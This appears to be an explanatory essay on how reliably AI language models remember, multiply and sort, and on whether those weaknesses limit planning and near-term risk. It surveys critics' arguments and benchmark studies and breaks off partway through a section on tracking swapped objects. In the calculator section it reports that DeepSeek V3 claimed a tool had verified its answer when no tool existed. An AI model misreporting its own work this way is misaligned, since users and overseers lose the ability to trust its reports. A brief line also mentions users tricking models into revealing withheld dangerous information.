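# Unreliable memory, arithmetic and sorting in AI models, and what they mean for planning and near-term risk

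## The claim and the argument behind it

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent prose and working computer code. They also make mistakes on tasks that a pocket calculator or a written list would handle, such as keeping track of items, multiplying long numbers and putting things in order. The critics' combined argument is that a system that cannot remember, calculate and sort dependably cannot carry out general plans, and therefore poses limited danger over the next few years. This argument took its current form in 2023 and 2024, when the model under discussion was usually OpenAI's GPT-4, and many of its best-known examples still come from that period.

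### One number to change

Cal Newport's *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters* (2024) takes its main example from a 2023 talk at MIT by Sébastien Bubeck, then a computer scientist at Microsoft Research. Bubeck's team had asked GPT-4 to change a single number on the left side of the equation 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 so that the sum came to 106. GPT-4 gave a wrong answer.

The sum has to rise by 14. Raising the 4 by one adds 7, raising the 7 by one adds 4, and raising either 8 by one adds 8. Of these amounts, only 7 divides 14, so the only whole-number solution is to change the 4 to a 6, which gives 42 + 64 = 106. The puzzle calls for looking ahead in the sense that a solver has to work out how a change would affect the total before settling on it.

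Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, set this failure beside others. GPT-4 was asked to write a poem that made sense and whose last line reversed the first. It opened with "I heard his voice across the crowd", so its last line was nonsense. Other researchers had found that it did poorly at stacking blocks, at the Towers of Hanoi (a puzzle about moving disks between pegs) and at scheduling shipments. Newport argued that all these tasks require simulating the future, as people do when they choose a checkout line or decide whether to move house. He then made a much stronger claim, that language models "can't perform true planning" because information flows through their fixed structure in one direction, without loops. In his view, this would remain true however large the models grew and however long their developers trained them.

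The puzzle is weak evidence for that. Bubeck took it as a sign of "shaky" arithmetic. A solver could fail it by getting 7 × 6 wrong or by picking a number before checking what followed from it, and the failure alone doesn't show which happened. A different puzzle, from Second Thoughts' *GPT-4 Doesn't Figure Things Out, It Already Knows Them*, is clearer evidence of choosing too early. GPT-4 had to choose numbers that could be joined to form a prime. It chose 2, 3 and 7, joined them into 237 and declared the result prime, although 237 is 3 × 79. Reordering the digits would not have helped, because they add up to 12 and every arrangement is therefore divisible by 3.

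Newport asked whether the weakness makes people safe from something like HAL 9000, the ship's computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001*, and answered "Not necessarily." Other kinds of AI program can simulate the future, and developers were already joining such programs to language models. He thought that how well people combine different systems deserved more attention than the size of any one language model.

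### How a model produces an answer

Newport's claim about structure is right about only one part of a language model's operation. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes the machinery in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026). The network is a stack of layers. Text enters at the bottom as lists of numbers, each layer transforms them and passes them up, and the top layer produces a probability for every word that might come next. During training, a separate program adjusts the strengths of the network's connections so that the word that actually came next becomes more probable. Developers then train the model further on human judgements of its answers and, in most current systems, by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward, such as correct solutions, more likely.

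A model reads and writes in units called tokens. A token is often a word, part of a word or a few digits, so a number like 47323 may reach the network as two chunks rather than five separate digits. A single pass is one run of the network from input to next token. Because the number of layers is fixed, a single pass allows only a limited number of calculations in sequence, however hard the question is. If GPT-4 has to answer Bubeck's puzzle straight away, it must do all the trying out and comparing in the pass that produces the changed number. Newport's description fits that case well.

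A model doesn't stop after one token, though. It adds the token to its input and runs again. A reader raised this objection in a comment under Newport's post, saying that producing one token is a one-way process but producing a text is a loop. The text a model can read at one time, including its own earlier output, is its context window. A model can use that space for written reasoning (also called chain of thought), which consists of intermediate steps written before the answer. For the puzzle, these might be "the sum must rise by 14", "14 is two sevens" and "so the 4 becomes a 6". Each step is a small calculation, and later passes can read its result.

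Written steps help with calculation partly because they serve as memory. UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* explains that a model multiplying long numbers needs its earlier partial results to produce the later digits, and gets stuck if it can't store and retrieve them. Remembering and calculating therefore overlap, and a failure in one can look like a failure in the other.

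Developers can also give a model tools, which are outside programs that it calls by writing a request, such as a calculator, a code interpreter or a file store. With a code interpreter, a model could solve Bubeck's puzzle by writing a few lines that try every whole number up to 100 in each of the four positions. The model would have to write a correct program but do no arithmetic itself. "Unaided" means without tools, whether or not the model has room for written reasoning. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools: it acts, gets the result and acts again. An agent that changed the wrong number could compute the new total, find that it was not 106 and try again.

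So saying that a model "can't do" the puzzle may refer to a single pass, written reasoning, a model with a code interpreter, or an agent with several attempts, and it can be true of one and false of another. Newport's claim that these systems can't iterate is wrong because of the loop, but a particular model may still use the loop badly. It can write a bad step and build on it, and we can only find out how often that happens by testing.

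### What "reliable" can mean

The word "reliable" can refer to at least three different measurements: average accuracy, accuracy on the worst inputs, and the chance of finishing a long task without a mistake. Two hypothetical models could have the same average accuracy, 99% on a test of 1,000 sums, but differ on the worst inputs. Model A has a 1% chance of getting any sum wrong, so it scores 99% even on its worst inputs. Model B always gets the same 990 sums right and the other ten wrong, so it scores zero on those ten. Over a run of 100 sums picked at random from the test, with nobody checking, either model has a little over a one-in-three chance of finishing without an error.

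Asking a question several times and taking the majority answer corrects most random errors, like A's, but not systematic ones, like B's. With three attempts per question, A's error rate falls from 1% to about 0.03%, while B gives the same wrong answer all three times.

Real models make both kinds of error, and Mitchell's essay concentrates on the systematic kind. She calls the abilities of current systems "jagged" because skill at one task often doesn't predict skill at similar tasks, as it usually does in people. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, and the size of the five kiwis doesn't affect it. Researchers at Apple found that adding irrelevant details like this made every model they tested perform substantially worse. An average score on the original problems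 would not have revealed this weakness, so Mitchell wants testers to measure robustness to small changes as well as accuracy. She wrote in 2026 about AI systems in general, and acknowledges that they have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but some of her evidence concerns older models, including GPT-4.

In a policy report, New Lines Institute (2026) calls complex machine-learning models unreliable because their performance isn't guaranteed. This applies the standard of engineers of safety-critical equipment, who care most about how it performs on the worst inputs. By this standard, a model is unreliable even if its average performance is excellent, and human clerks are presumably unreliable too.

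In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yarrow Bouchard argues that raising reliability from 90% to 99%, and then to 99.9%, is often out of reach in practice because each step requires exponentially more training data. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means a system that can think, plan and learn as competently as a person.) Bouchard cites 2023 remarks by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who compared language models with his Tesla, which seemed able to do everything but was still far from reliable. Sutskever didn't expect the models to disappoint economically, but said that if they did, he would guess that poor reliability was the cause.

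Judging whether an AI model can carry out a plan requires an estimate of how likely it is to finish a long task. Most of the evidence that critics cite is average accuracy on single questions. To estimate the chance of finishing from that accuracy, one also has to know how many steps the task has, whether errors cluster in certain places, and whether anything catches them.

### Four premises

No single text sets out the whole argument. Assembled from its parts, it has four premises:

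1. Present models often make mistakes in memory, arithmetic and sorting.
2. Such mistakes ruin long tasks.
3. General planning, meaning the choice of a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, in whatever setting, depends on these operations.
4. Serious harm in the next few years would need general planning.

If all four hold, serious harm from these models is unlikely in that period.

Much of the case for premise 1, that models often err, comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks for decades. In *"Math is hard" — if you are an LLM* (2023), Marcus looked at MathGLM, a model trained on 50 million arithmetic examples. Without a calculator, MathGLM got 85% of five-digit multiplications right, against 5% for ChatGPT, 7% for GPT-4 and 100% for a calculator. MathGLM's accuracy fell as the problems grew, and Marcus inferred that it was matching new problems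 to similar ones from its training and had never learned the procedure for multiplying. He doesn't say whether the two chatbots wrote out their working, which can make a large difference with numbers of this size. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, traces his criticism to a 1998 paper in which he showed networks failing on simple problems unlike those in their training.

Near-calculator accuracy on numbers and lists of the size found in real tasks, under the conditions those tasks allow, would be evidence against premise 1. The conditions matter because Marcus's claim is about language models on their own. He accepted in 2023 that "some kind of hybrid may well work", and in *LLMs don't do formal reasoning* he says that symbol manipulation of the kind found in algebra and ordinary programming must be part of the mix. A language model with a code interpreter is a hybrid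 in a loose sense, though perhaps not the kind he has in mind.

Critics support premise 2, that such errors ruin long tasks, by pointing to the poor record of agents. In *Game over. AGI is not imminent*, Marcus (2025) cites the machine-learning researcher Andrej Karpathy's view that agents aren't anywhere close, the shortcomings of GPT-5, and an Apple study of models that write out their reasoning. The premise would fail if agents regularly finished long tasks by noticing and repairing their errors. Whether they can do this depends a good deal on the task. A mistyped line in a program usually produces an error message and a chance to fix it, while a wrong digit in a bank transfer may produce neither.

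Premise 3, that general planning depends on memory, arithmetic and sorting, has less explicit support than one might expect. Newport, the obvious person to cite for it, instead treats GPT-4's failures at the sum and at planning as symptoms of one cause, the inability to simulate the future. Bouchard lists reliability and hierarchical planning (breaking "make a sandwich" into "get some bread", then "walk to the kitchen", then "step over the cat") as two separate unsolved problems. Subbarao Kambhampati found that GPT-4 got 30% of its block-stacking plans right, as described in Communications of the ACM in 2023, but such evidence doesn't settle which view is correct. The views do lead to different predictions. A calculator and a notebook should make a model a better planner if planning depends on arithmetic and memory, but should fix the sums without much improving the plans if both weaknesses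 come from a missing ability to look ahead. A system that planned well in many settings but remained poor at exact recall and mental arithmetic would refute the premise, and people seem to be roughly such a system.

Hardly any of these writers defends premise 4, that serious harm would need general planning. Critics who do connect weak planning with low danger tend to argue from forecasts. They reason that if language models can't plan, AGI is not close, and neither are the dangers peculiar to AGI. Bouchard thinks AGI very unlikely within five to ten years. Newport, in an August interview carried by NSPR (2025), called GPT-5 a great piece of technology but not a transformative one. Neither statement covers the harm that a less capable system could do. Marcus took the multiplication results as a reason never to trust pure language models, which is a warning about relying on them. Mitchell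 also counts unpredictability among the hazards, and notes that users can trick models into giving out dangerous information they were trained to withhold, in which case a person supplies the plan. One realistic route to serious harm through short tasks, human planners or the errors themselves would refute premise 4 as a general claim, although the premise could still hold for particular kinds of harm.

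The conclusion needs all four premises. Without premise 2, for instance, models may err constantly and still complete their long tasks. If a premise is false, the argument gives no assurance that the models are safe, but it doesn't follow that they are dangerous. The premises must also concern the same set-up. Errors that a model makes in a single pass are weak evidence about an agent with a code interpreter and a file of notes, unless the agent makes the same errors.

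A forecast for the next few years also holds only if its premises stay true for that long. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist who tests models on long multiplication, told the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024) that GPT-4o already struggled with four-digit numbers. He said o1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, struggled mainly beyond nine digits. OpenAI released both models that year.

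## How reliably models do arithmetic

A language model can answer an arithmetic problem directly, write out its working first, or use a calculator or a program. Scores differ so much between these methods that they mean little unless the tester reports which one the model used.

When a model answers straight away, it usually needs several forward passes, because a long number takes up several tokens. But it writes only the answer, so any partial result has to stay inside the network.

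### A four-digit multiplication by hand

Testers like multiplication because it needs many partial results. In 4,827 × 3,596, every digit of one number multiplies every digit of the other, which makes 16 small products. Each column's total is the sum of its products and the carry from the column to the right.

| Column | Products | Their total | Carry in | Running sum | Digit to write | Carry out |
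|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7×6 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 7×9, 2×6 | 75 | 4 | 79 | 9 | 7 |
| Hundreds | 7×5, 2×9, 8×6 | 101 | 7 | 108 | 8 | 10 |
| Thousands | 7×3, 2×5, 8×9, 4×6 | 127 | 10 | 137 | 7 | 13 |
| Ten thousands | 2×3, 8×5, 4×9 | 82 | 13 | 95 | 5 | 9 |
| Hundred thousands | 8×3, 4×5 | 44 | 9 | 53 | 3 | 5 |
| Millions | 4×3 | 12 | 5 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| Ten millions | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

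From the bottom up, the digits give 17,357,892.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, give the general rule. Number the digits from the right, starting at zero, and call them a₀, a₁ and so on in one number and b₀, b₁ and so on in the other. The running sum for column k is then

ĉₖ = (the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + (the carry from column k − 1).

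The last digit of ĉₖ is the digit to write, and any digits before it form the carry. In the thousands column, ĉ₃ is 137, so the digit to write is 7 and the carry is 13.

The two ends of the answer are much easier than the middle. The final 2 depends only on 7 × 6. Rounding the two numbers to 4,800 and 3,600 gives 17,280,000, which supplies the leading 17. But the 7 in the thousands column depends on ten of the 16 products, and the 5 to its left depends on 13, so an estimate can't supply either digit. Adding two numbers is far easier, because each column holds only two digits and the carry is never more than 1.

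### GPT-4 in 2023

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's models of the time on multiplication. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and ChatGPT 55%. Accuracy was close to perfect on the smallest problems and fell to near zero as the numbers grew towards five digits each.

The researchers then tried to fix the weakness by training GPT-3, an older model, on about 1.8 million example multiplications. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. The same happened when the training examples included the working. Small networks sometimes learn a general method long after their scores have stopped improving, so the researchers also continued two training runs far beyond that point, at a cost of $50,000 and $40,000, but no general method appeared.

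Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of a new problem to pieces that appeared in their training data. The models had learned shortcuts that let them get the first digits of a product from the first digits of the two numbers, and the last digits from the last digits, even when the answer as a whole was wrong.

The paper went further and argued that telling a model to work step by step can't solve the problem, because a model that produces one token at a time lacks a rigorous grasp of the whole task. This was a fair reading of the 2023 results, in which written working helped on small problems but not on large ones. It hasn't held up, though, as a claim about language models in general. Newer models still produce text one token at a time, yet the best of them now multiply much longer numbers by writing out many steps.

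### What ordinary training misses

A network can fail to learn a procedure that it is able to carry out. Bai and colleagues showed this with networks that were tiny by current standards. They trained a two-layer network from scratch on 80,800 four-digit multiplication problems with their answers. They wrote all numbers backwards, units first, so that the network could produce the digits in the order that carries move.

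The network got about 1% of the answers right. It got about 81% of the individual digits right, but an answer counts only if all eight digits are correct. The network learned the units, the tens and the leading digit almost at once, and the hundreds a little later. It never learned the four digits between the hundreds and the leading digit, even when trained more than four times as long. A network with 12 layers did no better.

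The team compared this with a training method that gradually removes the working. At first, the examples included every partial product and running total. After each round of training, the researchers deleted eight more tokens of working, until only the problem and the answer remained. A two-layer network trained this way got all 1,000 test problems right without writing out any working. The researchers found that its first layer computed products of digit pairs and stored them at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer fetched the ones it needed for each digit of the answer. They could also read the running sums from this network's internal values much more accurately than from those of the network that had failed.

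The last experiment again used plain problems and answers, with no working at any stage, but added one training target. As the network produced each digit, it also had to predict the running sum for that digit's column, shown in the fifth column of the table above. The two-layer network then reached 99%.

Two layers were therefore enough. Standard training rewards predicting the correct next digit, and the network could make plenty of progress on the easy digits without learning to store the products needed for the middle digits. It learned to store them once the training signal targeted the running sum.

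The study tested only small networks that had to answer without writing out their working, so it doesn't tell us how well ChatGPT or Claude multiplies, although UChicago News introduced it with the claim that "even state-of-the-art systems fail" at four-digit multiplication. For larger models, Bai and colleagues cite papers from 2023 and 2024, and they acknowledge in a footnote that some recent commercial models do solve such problems, perhaps with tools. They also cite a network with two billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) that stalled at 95% accuracy after training on the task. They count that as another failure, as it would be for a calculator. But its accuracy was far above the small networks' 1%, so the result for 2 to 12 layers doesn't show that size makes no difference.

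A reply, *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026), argues that multiplication is hard for models because of how the digits are laid out. In a line of text, two digits that have to be combined may be far apart. If the products of individual digits are placed in a two-dimensional grid instead, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can do it. This is a good argument that multiplication isn't hard in itself, but it is less help to a general-purpose language model, which has to read numbers as a line of text.

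Developers of current models have mostly taken a different approach, reinforcement learning, and *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) suggests why it works. Small models were trained on multiplication examples, only some of which included the working. When 10% or 25% of the examples included it, the models got almost nothing right if they always chose the most probable next token. After reinforcement learning they got everything right. The models had probably learned the procedure from the worked examples but normally imitated the majority and answered at once. Consistent with this, in some runs where the models chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, accuracy was about equal to the share of worked examples. Rewarding correct answers then made writing out the working the normal response.

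### Inside a model that calculates

Researchers have looked for the method models use to answer many small sums directly. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four open models, including two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, using numbers small enough to fit in a single token, which for the smaller Llama meant up to 1,000. To find which parts of the network mattered, the researchers replaced the values in one part with values from a different sum and measured how much the answer changed. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the model's performance.

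Each of these neurons follows a crude rule. When the smaller Llama model computes 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of every number in that range. Other neurons respond when one of the two numbers falls within a certain range, or to some other simple pattern. The model answers 158 because more of these neurons raise the probability of 158 than of any other number, though no single neuron computes it. Nikankin and colleagues call this method a "bag of heuristics", as distinct from a general procedure like the column method or a memorised table of answers. They could assign 91% of the most important neurons to a rule of this kind.

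The study covered only sums that the models got right, and only small numbers, so its results don't show what happens in a long multiplication. They do suggest why direct answers fail as numbers grow. It isn't obvious how a set of overlapping rules that can single out one number among a thousand could do the same among ten million.

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) summarises work from 2024 that found a more orderly method. Some parts of a network estimated the size of the answer, while others worked out exact remainders, such as whether it was odd or even. Both represented numbers as waves, with slow waves for size and fast ones for remainders. The right answer is the one that fits the estimate and all the remainders. If one of these signals is slightly off, the answer will be wrong but plausible.

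Bolton and colleagues found errors of about this kind in small models limited to ten tokens, too few to show any working. When Qwen3.5-2B, an open model with two billion parameters, got a multiplication wrong, its answer was off by 1.1% on average. It got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, and in 92.7% of those cases the wrong digit and the correct one were both odd or both even, compared with about 44% expected by chance. For 99 × 55 = 5,445, a wrong tens digit might give 5,425 or 5,465, but rarely 5,435. The pattern was much weaker in the other Qwen models and absent in similar-sized models from Meta and Google.

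Users can easily miss errors like these. Someone who checks a product by rounding the two numbers will catch a missing zero, but not a tens digit that is off by two.

### Direct answers in recent models

The five models in that test scored between 25% and 61% overall, and nearly half the problems used pairs of two-digit numbers. On pairs of three-digit numbers, Qwen3.5-2B scored 26.5%. These figures date from October 2026, but the models are far smaller than those behind the main chatbots.

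Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight leading models, including GPT-5 and versions of Gemini 2.5, with long written reasoning and with little or none. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits, and many were decimals. The models did very well on addition and averages in both conditions, but with little or no reasoning they did poorly on multiplication, division, powers and standard deviations. On those four tasks, no model with little or no reasoning scored above 60% on a measure that counts the correct leading digits before the first mistake.

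That measure is lenient, although the problems are hard. A score of 60% on a single 15-digit result would mean that the first nine digits were right, which is accurate enough for an engineering estimate but not for a bank balance.

With reasoning, the models scored much higher, but they used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. The upper figure is roughly the length of a short book. Kreitner and colleagues argue that this rules out long chains of such calculations, which is true if a model has to do them all in writing. They told the models not to use calculators but couldn't check whether the commercial ones complied, so they treat those models' scores as upper limits.

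Direct answering improves from one generation of models to the next, but more slowly than answering with written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers many kinds of questions, with no written reasoning allowed. It measures time horizons, which are the lengths of tasks, in human working time, that models complete at a given success rate. These horizons have doubled about half as fast as those of agents that can reason in writing on software tasks, which doubled every 182 days. Redwood Research explains the gap by saying that most of the gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning. The questions include some factual recall, so the result doesn't measure arithmetic alone, but it agrees with what Kreitner and colleagues found for multiplication.

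### Two tests from 2026 that seem to disagree

S. Anand's *LLM Mental Math* (2025) is an informal test that gives each model five tries at each of seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 right. Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Mini each got 30. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got 10.

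Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, found that models did much worse on 10,000 multiplications presented as text, images and, where a model accepted it, sound. They measured difficulty by "arithmetic load", the total number of digits multiplied by the number of digits that aren't zero. The load of 47 × 36 is 4 × 4 = 16. Accuracy fell steeply as the load rose and was often near zero beyond 100, the load of two five-digit numbers without zeros.

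Balter and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's results. For typed numerals, the curves predict these accuracies:

| Model | 3 × 3 digits (load 36) | 4 × 4 digits (load 64) | 5 × 5 digits (load 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 18% | under 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 21% | under 1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 98% | 67% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 68% | 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 97% | 72% | 8% |

The fits are rough, so these figures are approximate. The format mattered less than the load. When asked only to read the numbers, the models were right more than 99% of the time in every format. The errors came from the calculation, although GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 did noticeably worse with images of numbers spelled out in words.

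By this table, GPT-5.4 should fail at nearly everything in the upper half of Anand's test. But GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller model from the same family, got 30 out of 35 attempts right there. Only 20 of the 35 attempts were at the four smallest problems, so at least 10 of the 15 at the three largest were correct. The easiest of these three has a load of 132, where the curve for GPT-5.4 is almost zero. A smaller model is unlikely to be that much better at the same task, so the two tests probably used different tasks.

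The most likely difference is how much working the models wrote. Balter and colleagues don't state the reasoning setting for each model, but they report one exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made no mistakes up to a load of 100. It produced at least ten times as many tokens as the other models and took over an hour for each format, while they took minutes. When the researchers extended the test to find its limit, its accuracy began to slip at a load of about 360, with problems like 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. Models in Anand's test could certainly write out their working, because he describes the tricks they used. OpenAI's o3-mini, for instance, rewrote 8,901,234 as 9,000,000 − 98,766. In his summary, Anand doesn't give the reasoning settings or say whether any model had tools.

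A perfect score in Anand's test is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that made mistakes 5% of the time would still have about a one-in-six chance of getting 35 out of 35. The test has only seven different problems, and their digits mostly run in order, so some of the answers may well be on web pages that the models trained on. Anand himself calls the test an informal check. He also points out a flaw in the comparison with May 2025, when no model solved the largest problem. His answer key came from JavaScript, a programming language that normally stores whole numbers exactly only up to about 16 digits, so the correct 18-digit product was rounded. A model that gave the right answer in 2025 could have been marked wrong.

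Still, the two tests are reasonably consistent. Models from late 2025 and early 2026 were good at three-digit multiplication and unreliable at four digits when they did little working, but the best could multiply nine- or ten-digit numbers when they did enough. Yuntian Deng described roughly the same split between GPT-4o and o1 in 2024. Two years later, "models can't multiply" was still true of direct answers to large problems.

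Writing out the steps doesn't guarantee that a model performs them correctly. Balter and colleagues gave two Qwen models extra training on worked examples of a single method, such as column multiplication or rounding and correcting. The training turned 230 right answers wrong and 5 wrong answers right. The models knew the method but repeatedly left out a partial product. The researchers found no dropped carries.

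Repeating a calculation helps only if the errors vary. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open reasoning models 32 attempts at each of a set of additions and multiplications, using numbers of one to ten digits in base 10 and base 7. Models with similar accuracy on the first attempt differed widely in how many problems they solved at least once. Evidently, some models' mistakes were scattered, while others kept failing at the same problems. Even when one of the 32 answers is right, it is useful only if someone can identify it. The easiest way to do that for arithmetic is with a calculator, which makes the repeated attempts unnecessary.

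### Using a calculator

A program multiplies two ten-digit numbers in far less than a second and gets the same answer every time. For a model that can call one, the length of the numbers is no longer the problem. The model still has to choose the right calculation, copy the numbers correctly and use the result. Kreitner and colleagues list these steps as new places for errors and delays. Anand and Balter and colleagues gave their models ready-made calculations, so their scores don't measure how often a model picks the wrong one. In the kiwi problem from Mitchell's essay, a model that subtracts the five small kiwis will get 185 instead of 190 even with a perfect calculator.

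Kreitner and colleagues call both tools and long reasoning "crutches". They want models to calculate within a single pass, and they propose writing every number as one token that contains its binary form, much as computers store it. Small models they trained with these tokens learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly. Their objection to tools and long reasoning makes sense if the aim is a model that handles thousands of numbers with little compute. It matters much less for whether an AI system can carry out a plan that involves some sums, since an agent with a code interpreter can do them in code whenever it needs to.

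An agent with access to a calculator still has to use it. In Anand's 2025 test, DeepSeek V3's check of its own multiplication included a claim that a "reliable computational tool" had confirmed the result, but no such tool existed. A model can generate the statement that it used a calculator without having used one, so anyone who needs to know has to look at the log of its tool calls.

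## Sorting a list and tracking an order that changes

A list is sorted correctly if its items are in order and are exactly the items of the original list. Suppose someone asks a model to sort 58, 12, 91, 33, 7, 46. The answer 7, 12, 33, 46, 91 is in order but omits 58. The answer 7, 12, 33, 46, 58, 60, 91 is also in order but adds 60. A reader will find these errors only by comparing the answer with the original list, which few people will do for 200 items.

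### A test with 1,440 lists

In *SortBench*, Herbold (2025) scored the two conditions separately. Seven models each sorted 1,440 lists of 2 to 256 items, which were whole numbers, decimals, English words, random strings of letters, or number words such as "three". The models had no tools and were told to output only the sorted list. Five had to start on the list straight away. The other two, OpenAI's o3-mini and the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, could reason in writing first.

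The two scores are:

order = 1 − (share of all pairs in the wrong order + share of neighbouring pairs in the wrong order) / 2

faithfulness = 1 − (share of items missing + share of items added) / 2

The total score for a list is the average of these two scores, multiplied by a format score that drops below 1 if the answer isn't a proper Python list.

The answer above that left out the 58 gets 1 for order and about 0.92 for faithfulness, so its total is 0.96. A 256-item answer with one item missing gets 0.999. A model that scores 0.97 could therefore have made a small mistake in nearly all of its lists, so the score isn't the share of lists it sorted correctly.

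| Model | Order | Faithfulness | Total | Total at 8 items | Total at 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.990 | 0.965 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 0.963 |
| GPT-4o | 0.940 | 0.937 | 0.914 | 0.991 | 0.873 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.919 | 0.823 | 0.842 | 0.977 | 0.796 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.962 | 0.891 | 0.819 | 0.995 | 0.716 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.944 | 0.875 | 0.795 | 0.932 | 0.702 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.915 | 0.716 | 0.704 | 0.964 | 0.528 |
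| DeepSeek-r1-70b | 0.887 | 0.677 | 0.524 | 0.906 | 0.345 |

Herbold weighted each list length by its number of items, so the 256-item lists count for half of a model's total score. The models did well on short lists. On lists of up to 16 items, o3-mini averaged 1.000 with no variation, so it must have sorted all 720 perfectly.

Some of the lost points have little to do with sorting. The two Claude models often left off the closing bracket, and DeepSeek's model often added an explanation after the list. Either fault would break a program that expected only a correctly formatted list, but a person could still use the answer.

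### How lists lose their items

All seven models scored lower for faithfulness than for order. They dropped items from long lists and added new ones, mostly when each item took up many tokens, as random strings and long decimals do. Llama 3.1 often left out minus signs. Most models made mistakes even on lists that were already in order, which they only had to repeat.

Number words caused a different failure. On long lists of them, o3-mini often converted the words to numerals and sorted those, so "two, ten, five" would become "2, 5, 10" instead of the alphabetical "five, ten, two". The result was in order but contained none of the original items. DeepSeek's model sometimes sorted number words by value even after it had correctly written in its reasoning that the task required alphabetical order. The models that didn't reason in writing never converted the words, although GPT-4o put long lists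 of them in the wrong order.

The two models that used written reasoning came first and last, so its effects were mixed. DeepSeek's model often copied out the whole list repeatedly while checking it, and could lose an item each time. Its reasoning was longest, on average, when the final answer was unusable. Herbold blames "overthinking", which is plausible, but harder lists could also have caused both the longer reasoning and the worse answers.

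GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model without built-in written reasoning, lost items in much the same way. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025), it sorted lists of US presidents into chronological order. It didn't omit or add anyone on lists of up to ten names. Over all 200 trials, it left out at least one president in 42 and added at least one in 64. On lists of 40 names, it added someone 85% of the time. It tended to leave out early presidents such as James K. Polk and add recent ones such as Barack Obama. The researchers suggest that the model was falling back on the complete list it had learned in training.

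All of these models are now old. Herbold planned to release new lists every year, but there appear to be no published SortBench results for models from 2026. The nearest recent evidence comes from *ListQA* (2026), which tests models on factual questions that they answer with lists from memory. On 1,319 questions where the order mattered, three models often gave the right items in the wrong order, even when told to follow the correct one. But a model can fail that test because it doesn't know the order, so the result doesn't show how well current models sort a list they are given.

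### Problems that fit into one pass

In theory, sorting is easy for transformers, the networks behind nearly all of these models. Each layer of a transformer processes all positions in the text at once and lets each position use information from others. Theorists compare a pass through a transformer with a circuit, a network of simple gates that switch on or off depending on the signals they receive. A circuit's depth, the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, limits how many steps it can perform in sequence.

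TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input. These circuits may grow wider with the input, within limits, and each gate can take in any number of signals and test whether at least a given number of them are on. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when each gate takes in at most two signals but the depth may grow by a fixed number of layers each time the input doubles in length. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, and most theorists believe that NC¹ contains others too, but nobody has proved it.

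*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a single pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and internal numbers whose length in bits grows only as the logarithm of the input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than real models use.

Sorting falls within TC⁰ because each item's position depends only on how many items are smaller. In the list 58, 12, 91, 33, 7, 46, four numbers are smaller than 58, so it goes fifth. One is smaller than 12, so it goes second. None of these comparisons depends on another, so a circuit can make them all at the same time and then count the results using gates that test for "at least this many".

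Multiplying whole numbers is in TC⁰ too, as Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, note.

### Five objects that change places

Following a series of swaps is a different task from sorting a list. For example, five objects, A to E, start in positions 1 to 5, and someone swaps the contents of two positions at a time.

| Swap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
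| Start | A | B | C | D | E |
| Positions 1 and 3 | C | B | A | D | E |
| Positions 3 and 5 | C | B | E | D | A |
| Positions 2 and 4 | C | D | E | B | A |
| Positions 1 and 5 | A | D | E | B | C |

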